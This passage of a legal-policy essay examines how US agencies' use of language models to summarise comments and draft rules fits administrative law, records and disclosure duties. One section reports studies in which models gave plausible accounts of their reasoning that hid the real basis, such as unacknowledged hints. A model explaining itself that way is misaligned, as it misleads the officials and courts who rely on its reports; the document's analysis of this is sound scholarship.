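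### Summaries of scientific evidence

The same kind of omission can occur when a model summarises research. Suppose an agency has 12 studies of whether a pesticide harms bees, of which nine found no harm and three found some. The model might accurately write that most studies found no harm. But if those nine tested honeybees in laboratories and the other three tested wild bees in fields, the summary has left out the evidence that matters most for a rule about wild bees.

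A summary can omit uncertainty in a similar way. If estimates from the three field studies range from 2% to 30% of a colony killed by the pesticide, "about 15%" is a fair midpoint, but an official who sees only that number will not know that the harm could be twice as large. Or if an advisory panel votes seven to two that the risk is low, with both bee specialists dissenting, "the panel concluded that the risk was low" would be true but would hide the disagreement.

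An agency may disagree with the three studies or the two specialists for good reasons, such as a small sample or a flawed method. But it has to give those reasons, and an official cannot do so for a study that the summary left out. Singha Roy and colleagues measured a tendency of AI research tools to overstate their conclusions, which makes this risk more than hypothetical.

Coverage can also be measured for evidence, as the share of material findings in the record that the summary reports. But while the set of comments is fixed when the comment period closes, the relevant research may extend well beyond the agency's files. A summary could therefore report every finding in the record and still omit an important study that is missing from it.

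Public comments can partly make up for evidence missing from an agency's analysis, because a scientist who notices that a study was left out can send it in. If the agency then uses a model to summarise the comments and the model omits the scientist's letter, the agency misses the study again.

### What would be a fair comparison with people?

Agencies have long paid contractors to summarise comments, and people miss things too. A contractor tired from reading thousands of letters may miss more than a model would. Levin recounts that in 1977 a federal appeals court criticised an agency for leaving "vital questions" in the comments "completely unanswered". He also cites research by the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who found that officials tend to pay more attention to industry and other experienced participants than to ordinary citizens.

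Rejecting a tool just because it misses some points would therefore be wrong, but an agency also should not assume that a tool is as good as a contractor because it is faster. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's average saving of 94% in comment-processing time does not measure omissions.

In a fair comparison, the contractor and the model would each summarise the same complete docket, including attachments, at the same length. Before seeing either summary, several lawyers and subject experts would read the comments and agree on a list of material points, marking any they disputed. Other reviewers would then score the summaries without knowing which one the model wrote. These reviewers should report coverage separately for points that only one commenter raised, because a high average could hide the failures that matter most. They should also count distorted points, because a summary that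 includes every objection but weakens them is not very useful.

Reading whole dockets is expensive, so researchers could also test a tool by planting known objections in old ones, for example on page 40 of an attachment or in a badly written letter. They would need many, because even if the tool found all of 50 planted objections, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The planted objections would also have to resemble real ones, because a model may easily spot a clear, self-contained criticism but miss one that depends on a table elsewhere in the file.

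The comparison should include people working with a model, which is how most agencies say they will use these tools. In a small experiment by Najera and colleagues, a person labelled 40 comments and revised 21 of the labels after seeing the models' labels. Nine of the revisions introduced an idea that neither the person nor the models had suggested in the first round. Seeing other readings evidently led the person to think again, but the experiment did not measure whether the new labels were better.

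## Does the law require a person to do the reasoning?

The APA does not specify whether a person must do an agency's reasoning. It requires "the agency" to consider the comments and state the basis for its rule, and when it was enacted in 1946, only people could do either. Lawyers disagree about how these requirements apply when a language model writes the reasons. Some think the statute requires substantive human involvement. Others expect courts to look only at the final explanation and the evidence for it. A third group would have judges review a rule more closely when the tool supplied more of the judgement.

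The cases best support a modest requirement that an official with the authority to decide must consider the matter and actually decide it. Other people, or software, may do the drafting. Challengers will rarely be able to prove that an agency violated this requirement.

### The one who decides must hear

The strongest precedent for human involvement comes from a dispute over the rates that agents at the Kansas City stockyards charged for selling animals. A statute allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to set those rates, but only after a "full hearing". The agents alleged that he had cut their rates without reading or hearing any of the evidence or arguments, and that he knew only what his employees had told him.

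In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order could not stand if the official who issued it had not considered the evidence, even if the government showed that the evidence supported the findings. Courts treat an official's findings as conclusive because they assume that the official studied the evidence, so findings made without studying it do not warrant that deference. "The one who decides must hear," the Court wrote, but it allowed assistants to gather, sift and analyse the evidence as long as the official then considered it.

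When the case went back for trial, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the large record, read the briefs, and adopted findings that his staff had drafted, with some changes to the rates. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to examine how much he had read. It struck down the order because the staff who drafted the findings had also argued the government's case, and the agents had no chance to see and answer those findings first.

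In a later case, staff assistants to members of the National Labor Relations Board had voted on the members' behalf not to review a regional director's decision. According to *Decision-Making Responsibility* (1974), a federal appeals court found no evidence that the members normally checked such votes, and held that they could not give their staff a general authorisation to make quasi-judicial decisions (those that resemble a court's). A standing instruction to let an AI model decide would have the same flaw.

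Most agency rules do not come from proceedings of this kind, and the 1936 decision distinguished the stockyard case from "ordinary administration". According to LSU Law's *Agency Head*, the need for a personal decision is strongest in adversarial hearings and weakest in notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency head often has to decide personally rather than rubber-stamp the staff's decision, but does not have to read the whole record or write the explanation. *Morgan* therefore gives little support to the idea that a person must write a rule's preamble.

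### The case against rubber-stamping

In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis, two lawyers from the policy group Governing for Impact, consider an extreme case. A model picks a rule to change, decides how to change it, writes the reasons and rebuts the comments, and staff sign the result after a cursory look. They argue that this would plausibly violate the APA even if the text read well.

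Ascher and Lewis's best argument rests on the words of the statute, which lets an agency adopt a rule only after "consideration of the relevant matter presented". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" of comments may breach this duty. Ascher and Lewis contrast that with DOGE's plans, which allowed 12 minutes for a person to review a proposal and 0.01 seconds per comment. The second figure is roughly 12 minutes divided by 100,000 comments, so in practice nobody would read most of them.

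Another argument is that an agency must justify its choice of tool. When an agency relies on a mathematical model, it has to explain the model's assumptions and defend them if someone challenges them. By analogy, it should explain how it chose, prompted and tested a language model. The analogy works well if the output serves as evidence, such as an estimate of how many commenters raised the issue of flooding. It is weaker if the language model only drafted a paragraph and staff checked every source, because agencies do not have to explain why they trusted a junior lawyer's draft.

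Ascher and Lewis's argument about closed minds is more speculative. A court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", though they know of no case in which a challenger has proved this. They suggest that a model with the wrong instructions may be unable to produce a response that concedes a sound objection. The legal test concerns the official who decides, so it probably would not apply to a drafting tool. But an official who asks a model only for rebuttals may never learn that one of the objections was right.

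Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and accept that fully automated rulemaking may prove unrealistic. They leave open how much human involvement the law requires when agencies use AI less aggressively, as most agencies say they do.

### The case for judging only the explanation

Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, doubt that the APA will constrain agencies' use of AI much. Nothing in the Act bars agencies from using software to gather evidence or even to recommend a policy. Agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments. They often settle most of a rule before the comments arrive, then write their answers to withstand a lawsuit. If an agency supports its final rule well, answers the significant comments and explains the rule coherently, Jones and Ünel think a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI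 unless something outside the rule raises suspicion.

The last round of the stockyard litigation supports that prediction. The agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and why he disregarded a memorandum from one of his officials. The record ran to 1,340 printed pages, plus thousands of pages of exhibits. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court majority wrote that he should never have faced such questions. It compared them to asking a judge how he reached a decision, which it said would destroy judicial responsibility.

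Under the *Morgan* decisions, officials must consider the evidence, but challengers have little means of checking whether they did. The duty still matters because honest officials follow the law even when nobody can catch them breaking it, and because evidence can emerge without anyone questioning an official. For example, an email or a computer log might show that someone approved a 300-page draft four minutes after receiving it.

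Jones and Ünel's position is less secure as an account of what the law requires. They write that the final rule must be "the product of reasoned judgment", which describes how the rule came about as well as how it reads. They also warn that a judge who already doubts a rule may be more willing to strike it down after learning that AI helped to justify it. They advise agencies to have a model set out several options with their pros and cons, because choosing among three standards is safer than adopting the only one the model proposed.

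### When the stated reason is not the real one

Courts sometimes look behind a well-written explanation. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in voting.

Internal documents described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) suggested otherwise. The Secretary had begun working to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking of the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why he wanted it but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials first tried to get two other offices to request the question. The Justice Department showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General,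 and Commerce staff contributed heavily to the department's letter. The justices concluded, by five votes to four, that the only stated reason seemed "contrived", and sent the decision back to the agency.

The majority faulted the decision because the stated reason did not explain it. The majority did not require officials to disclose every motive, and it accepted that officials may arrive with firm preferences, act partly for political reasons, and have staff find legal support for a policy they already want. Justice Thomas, dissenting, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared endless litigation over motives.

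An official who has already decided to repeal a rule can ask a language model, rather than a policy director, for the best available justification and receive one in seconds, with a source for every sentence. This is not unlawful in itself, because the official may find some of the reasons convincing and act on them. But if none of them influenced the decision, the repeal has the same defect as the census question.

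Proving that would be difficult. In the census case, challengers obtained more than 12,000 pages of internal material after the government accepted a ruling that its record was incomplete. The Supreme Court said that reviewing such an extensive record in this kind of case is rare and should be. Saved prompts could provide similar evidence about an AI-drafted rule, if a court ever saw them.

### Outsiders and contractors

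Agencies can usually delegate decisions to their own staff but not to outsiders. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had let state commissions decide which network parts established telephone companies had to share with competitors. The D.C. Circuit struck down that delegation in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004). It presumed that an agency may not delegate its decisions to an outside body without evidence that Congress allowed it.

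The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023), credits the opinion with bringing order to a confusing area of law. The opinion allows an agency to ask outsiders for facts and advice, but not to rubber-stamp their decisions and call them advice.

A model that agency staff run is a tool, not an outside body with its own authority, so the case does not directly apply. It would become more relevant if staff always accepted the model's recommendation, because the officials whom Congress chose would then no longer be making the agency's decisions.

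Contractors who write environmental impact statements are a closer comparison. Consultants have long drafted these documents, and applicants may now prepare their own. NEPA still requires the agency to evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. Courts required something similar much earlier. In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), the Commission had relied on an impact statement that a state power authority wrote for its own transmission line. A federal appeals court held that the Commission had abdicated its responsibility by substituting the applicant's statement for its own.

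The comparison with consultants helps agencies that use models. An impact statement is not unlawful just because a consultant wrote it, and it would be odd to forbid an agency to use software for the same work. But the arrangement is lawful because the agency does its own evaluation. An official who skims a 150-page draft for 20 minutes has not evaluated it independently. Asking the model that wrote the draft whether it is sound is not an independent evaluation either.

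A model is less like a consultant when the agency has questions. A consultant's biologist can explain why she left out a survey, produce her field notes and defend her judgement under oath. She also has a professional reputation to lose. A model can produce an explanation too, but it may be new text unrelated to how the omission happened. The agency's own model may still be preferable in one respect to a consultant paid by the applicant, because no fee is at stake, though the model may still write what its user seems to want.

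### Rules based on a model's prediction

Some models do more than draft, because they supply the finding on which a rule depends. The Harvard Law Review note *Machine Rulemaking* (2025) describes three hypothetical rules of this kind:

- **Securities and Exchange Commission:** A model that looks for likely violations flags an unusual number of companies that lend securities for short periods. Past enforcement cases and the staff's own knowledge confirm the pattern, so the agency requires those companies to disclose more.
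- **Food and Drug Administration (FDA):** A model predicts that drugs with three particular features are extremely likely to harm children. Nobody knows why, and historical data do not confirm it, but the model did well in earlier tests. The agency requires extra testing of such drugs.
- **Social Security Administration:** A model sorts disability claims. It approves those that are very likely to succeed and puts the least promising ones behind other cases.

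The first rule raises no new legal problem, because the agency can justify it without mentioning the model. For the other two, the note concludes that the agencies could probably satisfy the APA by explaining how they designed, trained and tested their models. But that explanation would be about the models, not the drugs or the claims. Even a carefully designed model can fail. Amazon abandoned a recruiting model that had learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". If a statute required the FDA to consider three factors, the agency could enter all three into its model without knowing whether the model gave almost all the weight to two of them.

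Defenders of such models point out that officials' minds are hard to inspect too. The note replies that people know they may have to explain themselves, and that an official acting in good faith would notice something wrong if she delayed only claims from people called Daniel. This reply applies better to a narrow predictive model than to a current language model, which could probably recognise that pattern if someone asked it to look. Because failures are easier to notice than to predict, the note proposes annual reports on a model's errors and a right to challenge an agency's decision to keep using it.

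An agency that uses a model to draft an analysis should try to be in the same position as the Securities and Exchange Commission in the example. If its staff can support each reason from the record without relying on the model, the rule does not depend on knowing how the model produced that reason.

### Why a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones

Staff can ask a model to justify its recommendation, but Jones and Ünel note that staff may be unable to confirm that the answer reflects how the model reached that recommendation.

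In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models report their reasoning faithfully. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The accounts that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

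Another Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. When a user suggested an answer to a harder problem, the model worked backwards from it to find an intermediate number that would fit. The policy director in the census case did much the same when he looked for a rationale to fit a decision his boss had already made.

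These models are old, and newer ones may describe their reasoning more or less accurately. The hint experiment also used artificial questions instead of regulatory analyses. But both studies show that a model can give a clear, relevant explanation of its answer that is not the real one, so an agency cannot establish the true basis of a draft by asking the model.

In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review, Arvind Salem argues that a decision could be unlawful if the agency cannot know what a model considered. The agency then cannot know whether the model used a factor that Congress ruled out, which *State Farm* forbids. He is particularly concerned about commercial models, because their training data include social media posts, some of them racist, and licensing terms often keep the details from the government. Salem concludes that an agency using such a model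 to inform its decisions would, in some respect, be considering race.

This conclusion goes too far. Officials have also read racist remarks, and the legal question is whether they relied on those remarks. Salem offers no test showing that such material changed a regulatory draft. His concern is stronger when the agency cannot check the output independently, as with a score that ranks applicants, because an improper factor could decide the result without any sign of it in the explanation.

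Salem also recognises that courts have a similar problem with people. For example, the EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards, but its officials might do so unconsciously. Courts deal with this by policing the agency's procedures. Salem would hesitate to extend this approach to AI, partly because agencies need people but not AI, and partly because staff swear an oath and have whistleblower protections. But the official who signs an AI-drafted rule is still bound by that oath and has those protections. These safeguards help only if the official has examined the draft closely enough to know when to object.

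### Should scrutiny depend on the task?

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, want courts to adjust their scrutiny based on how much discretion the statute gives the agency, what the AI did, and whether the rule affects people's rights or safety. A court would look closely if a model helped set policy on shelters for pregnant immigrant teenagers in government care. It could be less strict if staff used a model to look up technical facts for a rule whose content Congress had mostly dictated.

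This approach would focus judges' effort where mistakes do the most harm, but its legal basis is uncertain. Section 706 contains a single arbitrary-and-capricious test, so a court might refuse to apply stricter review to AI-drafted analyses, as the Supreme Court in *Fox* refused to apply it to policy changes. The court could still use the three factors to judge how much explanation a particular rule needs, since arbitrary-and-capricious review always depends on the facts.

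On the factor concerning what the AI did, courts would also do better to ask whether the tool determined which evidence and options the official saw. Orbea and Froude worry less about summaries than about drafts because experts can make sure that a summary leaves nothing out, but experts cannot do this by reading the summary alone.

Orbea and Froude also argue that AI currently cannot consider evidence and give reasons for a choice. That claim is too strong for today's models, which can solve hard problems that require many steps. But better models would not settle the legal dispute. Judges reason well, but under *Chenery* they may not decide in the agency's place, so a model's skill does not entitle it to decide either.

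### What if an official studies the draft and agrees?

Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) compares models to junior employees, who can do useful research and drafting but whose managers have to review their work properly. Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model's output if checking it would take as much effort as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can easily check whether a rule fits one court decision, but checking whether it fits every relevant precedent could mean repeating all the model's research. Ascher presents these as principles of good management, not as rules that a court could enforce.

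A model's hidden reasoning stops mattering when the responsible official decides for her own reasons and gives those reasons in the explanation. In an invented example, a model drafts an analysis that recommends keeping the limit for a chemical in drinking water at 10 units instead of lowering it to 5, because three studies found no harm below 10. The official reads the studies and asks a toxicologist whether any of them covered infants. One did, and she decides to keep the limit mainly because of that study. She rewrites the explanation to say so.

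The model may have recommended 10 only because many older rules in its training data used that number. This no longer matters, because the document now gives the official's own reasons, and under *Chenery*, courts review the grounds on which the agency acted. Judges often use their law clerks' drafts in a similar way.

If the official had instead read only the draft, found it persuasive and signed it, a court would probably still accept the explanation. She would believe the reasons, and the 1941 *Morgan* decision would normally bar anyone from questioning her about how carefully she had checked them. But her belief would depend entirely on the draft's account of the evidence, so the agency would adopt any error in that account.

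Careful review may not be enough if the draft omits relevant evidence. Suppose a fourth study found harm to infants at 7 units and the model's draft left it out. The official could read every source in the draft, sincerely agree with the analysis and still overlook an important aspect of the problem. Someone who writes an analysis from scratch has to search for studies and may come across the fourth one. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling on this risk: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An official who starts from a model's draft therefore needs a way to find evidence independently of the draft, such as asking the toxicologist which studies she would have included before showing her the model's list.

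## What must an agency disclose and keep about its use of AI?

An agency has to disclose the main studies and data behind a rule, whoever drafted it. But no US law requires it to disclose that it used AI to create the rule, as Elliott noted in *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How* (WIRED, 2026). Prompts and drafts could show whether an official examined the evidence or just signed what a model wrote, but it is unsettled whether agencies have to show them to anyone.

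Three laws apply. The Federal Records Act determines what an agency must keep. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request documents, though the agency may withhold those covered by one of nine exemptions. The APA determines what the agency must show the public before it finishes a rule and what it must give a court afterwards. An agency might therefore have to keep a prompt but be free to withhold it from a requester and a court.

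### What belongs in the file

Suppose an agency uses a language model to draft a pesticide rule. The table shows the likely status of the files on its computers when the drafting is done. Apart from the first row, the entries are mostly predictions based on cases that did not involve AI.

| Item | Part of the administrative record? | Protected as deliberation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source documents | Yes, if the agency considered them | Studies and data, no |
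| Passages the tool retrieved | Their source documents, probably; the list of passages, unsettled | Unsettled |
| Model name and version | Unsettled, but likely if the output serves as evidence | Probably not |
| Prompts | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Comment classifications | Likely if the agency relies on them in its explanation | Possibly, if it does not |
| Intermediate drafts | Usually not | Usually |
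| Reviewers' edits | Usually not | Usually |

The last column refers to the deliberative process privilege, which lets an agency withhold opinions and advice given before a decision, so that staff can speak frankly. *Deliberating the Administrative Record and Deliberative Materials* reports that the Justice Department affirmed in 2017 that deliberative materials are not part of the administrative record, and defined them more broadly than the privilege does. Federal appeals courts have largely accepted this position, in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) and *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2023). In a recent lawsuit over staff cuts (available on FindLaw), the government argued that it did not have to list such documents, in which case a challenger may never learn that a prompt exists.

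Even source documents, the easiest item, become harder to handle when an agency uses a model to search them. If the model searches 10,000 files and shows staff 30, the agency has clearly considered those 30, but it is unclear whether the agency "indirectly" considered the other 9,970. Leaving all of those out of the record could hide a contrary study that the search missed, but including them could make the important evidence hard to find.

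The list of retrieved passages would help to settle such questions, because it shows what source material the model was given. The list consists of facts, which the deliberative process privilege does not normally cover. But in *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Train* (1974), the D.C. Circuit let the EPA withhold staff summaries of a long hearing on the pesticide DDT, because the choice of facts would reveal how staff had weighed the evidence. An agency could make the same argument about retrieved passages or a model's summary of comments. The argument is weaker if the model chose the facts, because the selection then reveals little about what any official thought.

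An agency has little reason to withhold the model's name and version, because they contain no opinion. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis needs both, since the vendor may update the model between the proposal and the final rule.

An agency has its strongest claim to withhold drafts and reviewers' edits, since they record what people thought before the decision. But edits may be its best evidence that someone reviewed a draft properly. According to Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), the judge in the lawsuits over the humanities grants that DOGE had ChatGPT assess noted that there was not one example of a person rejecting the model's rationale. An agency whose biologist corrected 40 errors in a draft might choose to put her edits in the record.

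### Are prompts deliberation?

HUD withheld more than 100 documents about its use of AI from Democracy Forward, the advocacy group that obtained the SweetREX slides. WIRED reports that HUD labelled some of them "deliberative AI input" or "draft of AI prompt". In *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy*, Harper objects that HUD had no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for withholding them, and fears that agencies could hide almost any policy by involving an algorithm.

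John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that conversations with a chatbot should not qualify, because computers "are not entitled to candor". Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard, was more sympathetic to the agency, saying that officials do not disclose their Google searches and that working through a problem may take several prompts.

Davisson's argument works better for outputs than for prompts, because the privilege protects officials' candour and the outputs come from a computer. If an official asks an AI tool, "What is the weakest part of our case for this rule?", the prompt reveals her doubts as clearly as an email to a colleague would. But an instruction that a tool applies to every regulation or every comment is more like a staff manual. It shows how the agency works, and there is much less reason to keep it secret.

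Two judges have ordered agencies to disclose material of this general kind. Judge Young did so in June 2025, in a lawsuit over terminated health research grants. His *Order on Motion to Complete the Administrative Record* (Young, 2025) required the government to add termination forms to the record because '"Guidance" is not "deliberation"'. He also granted the plaintiffs' request on "AI Use" and issued the same order in a companion case brought by Massachusetts. But he gave no reasons for the ruling on AI and did not describe the material, so other courts will find little in it to follow.

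In the humanities case, the government produced about 3,700 documents after the court found its first record incomplete, but it withheld others. McMahon (2026), in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ordered it to hand over all 96 documents still in dispute. One of her reasons was that the deliberative process privilege does not apply when a lawsuit directly challenges the government's reasons or intent. In May, McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, ruled against the government over more than 1,400 terminated grants. According to Sidley, the government had not originally produced some of the material about ChatGPT, and the judge then relied extensively on the prompts and outputs to reconstruct how officials had made their decisions.

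Her February order did not discuss AI, and she called it a "fact-specific application" of settled principles. It may not apply to ordinary challenges to rules. Every arbitrary-and-capricious claim concerns an agency's reasons in some sense, so a broad reading of the order would nearly abolish the privilege in such cases. Courts usually avoid that result by reviewing only the reasons the agency stated.

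### What the agency has to keep

A court can order an agency to produce prompts only if they still exist. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* leaves agencies a lot of discretion. Whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as whether staff rely on it in a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the guidance to 21 August.

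For example, an employee asks a chatbot some preliminary questions for a white paper, then changes topic and never uses or shares the answers. The questions and answers are probably not records, even if the platform stored them. A prompt that she saves in an agency system and sends to colleagues is probably a record.

Even if a model's draft is a federal record, staff may be able to delete it once they have turned it into the next version. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists, and a model's draft may fall into this category. But the memo covers only the Federal Records Act, not the separate duty to preserve evidence, which generally applies once an agency expects to be sued. Since opponents challenge many major rules in court, deleting drafts this early would be risky.

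In the memo's FOIA example, an agency may decide to keep the prompts it used to search for documents because it might later have to prove in court how it searched. An agency that used a model to look for significant comments could need the same proof.

The National Archives does not necessarily treat text that stays on a vendor's platform as "received" by the agency unless someone downloads or captures it for official use. In FedScoop's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws*, a lawyer named Zhou warned that an agency may be unable to search the vendor's storage when someone requests the documents.

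### Is the tool a method or a word processor?

The duty to disclose technical material during rulemaking comes mainly from *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The EPA had limited the dust that new cement plants could emit, based partly on tests at existing plants, but it released the details of those tests only after issuing the rule. The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back, reasoning that the public cannot comment usefully on critical data known only to the agency.

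In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit applied this duty to partly redacted studies. The FCC had written rules for internet service over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. It published the staff studies it relied on but blacked out the parts it said it had not relied on. The court required the FCC to release the full studies for comment, because an agency may not use the favorable parts of a study and withhold the rest.

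Then-Judge Kavanaugh, dissenting in part, argued that the *Portland Cement* duty has no basis in the text of the APA. He is now on the Supreme Court, which has told lower courts not to invent extra procedures for agencies. The duty may therefore not survive if the Court reviews it.

If the duty survives, it should apply when an AI tool supplies evidence. Suppose the pesticide agency uses a model to classify beekeepers' comments and writes that 62% of them reported no losses. Commenters cannot check that figure without knowing the categories, the instructions and the error rate. If the agency ran the model five times and published only the most convenient result, it would be doing much the same as the FCC did.

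An agency probably does not have to disclose its use of a model if the model only turned a toxicologist's notes into paragraphs and she checked them, just as agencies never had to disclose their use of word processors.

Search and sorting tools fall between these cases. They produce no evidence, but they affect which evidence an official sees. The tool hardly matters if staff read every comment. But if the agency relies only on the tool to conclude that nobody raised a problem, the tool is a method and the agency should explain how well it works.

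*Portland Cement* requires disclosure while the public can still respond, but an agency that uses AI to analyse comments does so after the comment period has closed. It could describe the tool in the proposal or run a second comment period, which would take longer.

The Netherlands has a broader rule for software that supplies part of a decision. One such program, AERIUS, calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project will deposit on protected nature areas. In a May 2017 case about permits for livestock farms, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, warned that such a program could become a "black box" that the people affected could not check or challenge. It held that the authorities had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS in full, in good time and without being asked.

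This duty resembles the one *Portland Cement* imposes in rulemaking, but the Dutch court applied it to individual permits. It also suits a program like AERIUS better than a language model, because an expert can examine and dispute AERIUS's equations, but no document lists the assumptions in a language model. The closest equivalent would be to publish the model version, the instructions, the sources and the results of tests on similar work.

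An American case also supports treating such programs as methods. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), two environmental groups requested all of OMEGA, an EPA program for estimating how carmakers would meet emissions standards. The EPA withheld part of it under the deliberative process privilege, but a federal appeals court in New York held that the privilege did not apply.

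### White House rules and pending bills

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules for agencies' use of AI. Its memo M-25-21 of April 2025 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI. According to PEER's summary, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material or significant effects on health, safety or rights. An agency could argue that a drafting tool never meets this definition because staff make the decision. A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing, and M-26-04 of December 2025 directs agencies to obtain basic documentation when they buy language models.

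The law also requires agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses. An inventory can show that a tool exists, but not which rule it helped to write. Some tools, such as SweetREX, are missing from the inventories.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, can only advise. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) cites its earlier advice on computer-generated comments, automated legal guidance and the use of algorithms to review old rules. In its general statement on AI, the Conference suggests that agencies "might prioritize transparency", which commits them to almost nothing.

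Congress has considered H.R. 67, which would promote AI for reviewing existing rules and handling mass comments, according to *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's (2026) memo for the campaign group Public Citizen. Public Citizen opposes the bill and wants agencies to label every document that AI wrote in whole or in part. S. 1708, a Senate bill, would put part of *Portland Cement* into statute. It covers the scientific, technical and economic information behind proposed rules, except anything that FOIA exempts. That exception could also cover prompts if courts accepted HUD's view of them.

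### Records requests and comments

In March 2026, PEER, a group that supports public employees who work on the environment, asked the EPA for records on AI, including its use in chemical safety decisions. The EPA found only two types of record, its public inventory and its "Final Impact assessments for high-impact EPA AI tools". It withheld the assessments as deliberative and reported no records in 13 other categories. PEER and its partner, the Free Information Group, appealed in September (PEER 2026).

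The EPA can argue that an assessment is advice, because it comes before the decision to deploy a tool. But the EPA calls these assessments final, and FOIA generally requires agencies to release factual parts that they can separate from the advice. The privilege might cover a recommendation to deploy a chemical screening tool, but it is hard to see why it would cover test results showing how often the tool is wrong.

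Other requests have also led to lawsuits. Mintz's *AI Accountability and Governance in Focus* reports that Democracy Forward sued four agencies in October 2025 for not answering requests about AI in rulemaking. The requests covered, among other subjects, the Office of Personnel Management's alleged use of AI to summarise comments on a rule that would make some civil servants easier to dismiss. In their formal answer, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (2026) and the other agencies denied every allegation they did not specifically admit.

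In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher proposes asking agencies about their AI use through the comment process, which would avoid the wait for a records request. Ascher's organisation submitted such a comment on the same civil service rule. It asked whether the agency had used AI, which product and prompts it had used, what the outputs were, and how staff had checked them. Ascher accepts that the APA may not require disclosure of every use, but argues that an agency probably has to give a reasoned response to legal and policy arguments for disclosure.

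A commenter can easily ask whether an agency used AI, but the agency may be able to dismiss a general question as irrelevant to the rule. A commenter would do better to point to a specific problem, such as a citation to a study that does not exist, and ask how it got there. The agency would then have to correct the citation or defend it. If the agency falsely denied using AI, the denial could also become evidence of bad faith.

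### What the government can learn from vendors

An agency cannot disclose information about an AI system that the vendor withholds. In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, Goodwin and Salem argue that this problem comes from how the government buys AI. Most purchases fall under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products. Agencies must use Part 12 wherever possible. The government may ask for more information than other customers get, but the vendor can refuse. In March 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause that would bind vendors on matters such as data control. Technology companies objected that the clause threatened their intellectual property.

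Goodwin and Salem recommend that agencies buy AI for rulemaking under Part 15, where they can negotiate terms on training information and audits, although this would be slower. They also claim that an agency generally cannot use a model bought under Part 12 in rulemaking and still comply with the APA, because the agency could not know whether the model had relied on an improper factor.

That claim is too broad for drafting tools, as long as staff can support every reason from the record. A list of training data would not show whether a particular web page influenced a particular rule. An agency would do better to negotiate for complete logs, notice of updates and continued access to the version it used.

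### The case against broad disclosure

The best argument against publishing everything is that an official who expects opponents to read her prompts may stop asking a model to attack her proposal or suggest an alternative, which could make the rule worse. An agency would largely avoid this problem by publishing only its standing instructions and the outputs it relied on.

Trade secrets are a good reason to withhold a vendor's model weights or source code, but a poor reason to withhold the model's name, the agency's own instructions or the documents the agency supplied. A contractor's custom instructions are a harder case because they may be both a commercial secret and the method the agency used.

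Reviewing AI records before release can also cause serious delay. A tool that processes 100,000 comments can produce at least as many outputs, and lawyers might have to check them for privileged or personal information. In the humanities case, the government's list of withheld documents had about 400 entries even though the case involved no rulemaking docket. But software can keep logs automatically at little cost, so an agency can save everything and review only what someone has a good reason to see. Saving too little can also cause delay, because an agency that cannot show how it reached a decision may have to make it again.

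## What do courts do when an agency's sources are missing or wrong?

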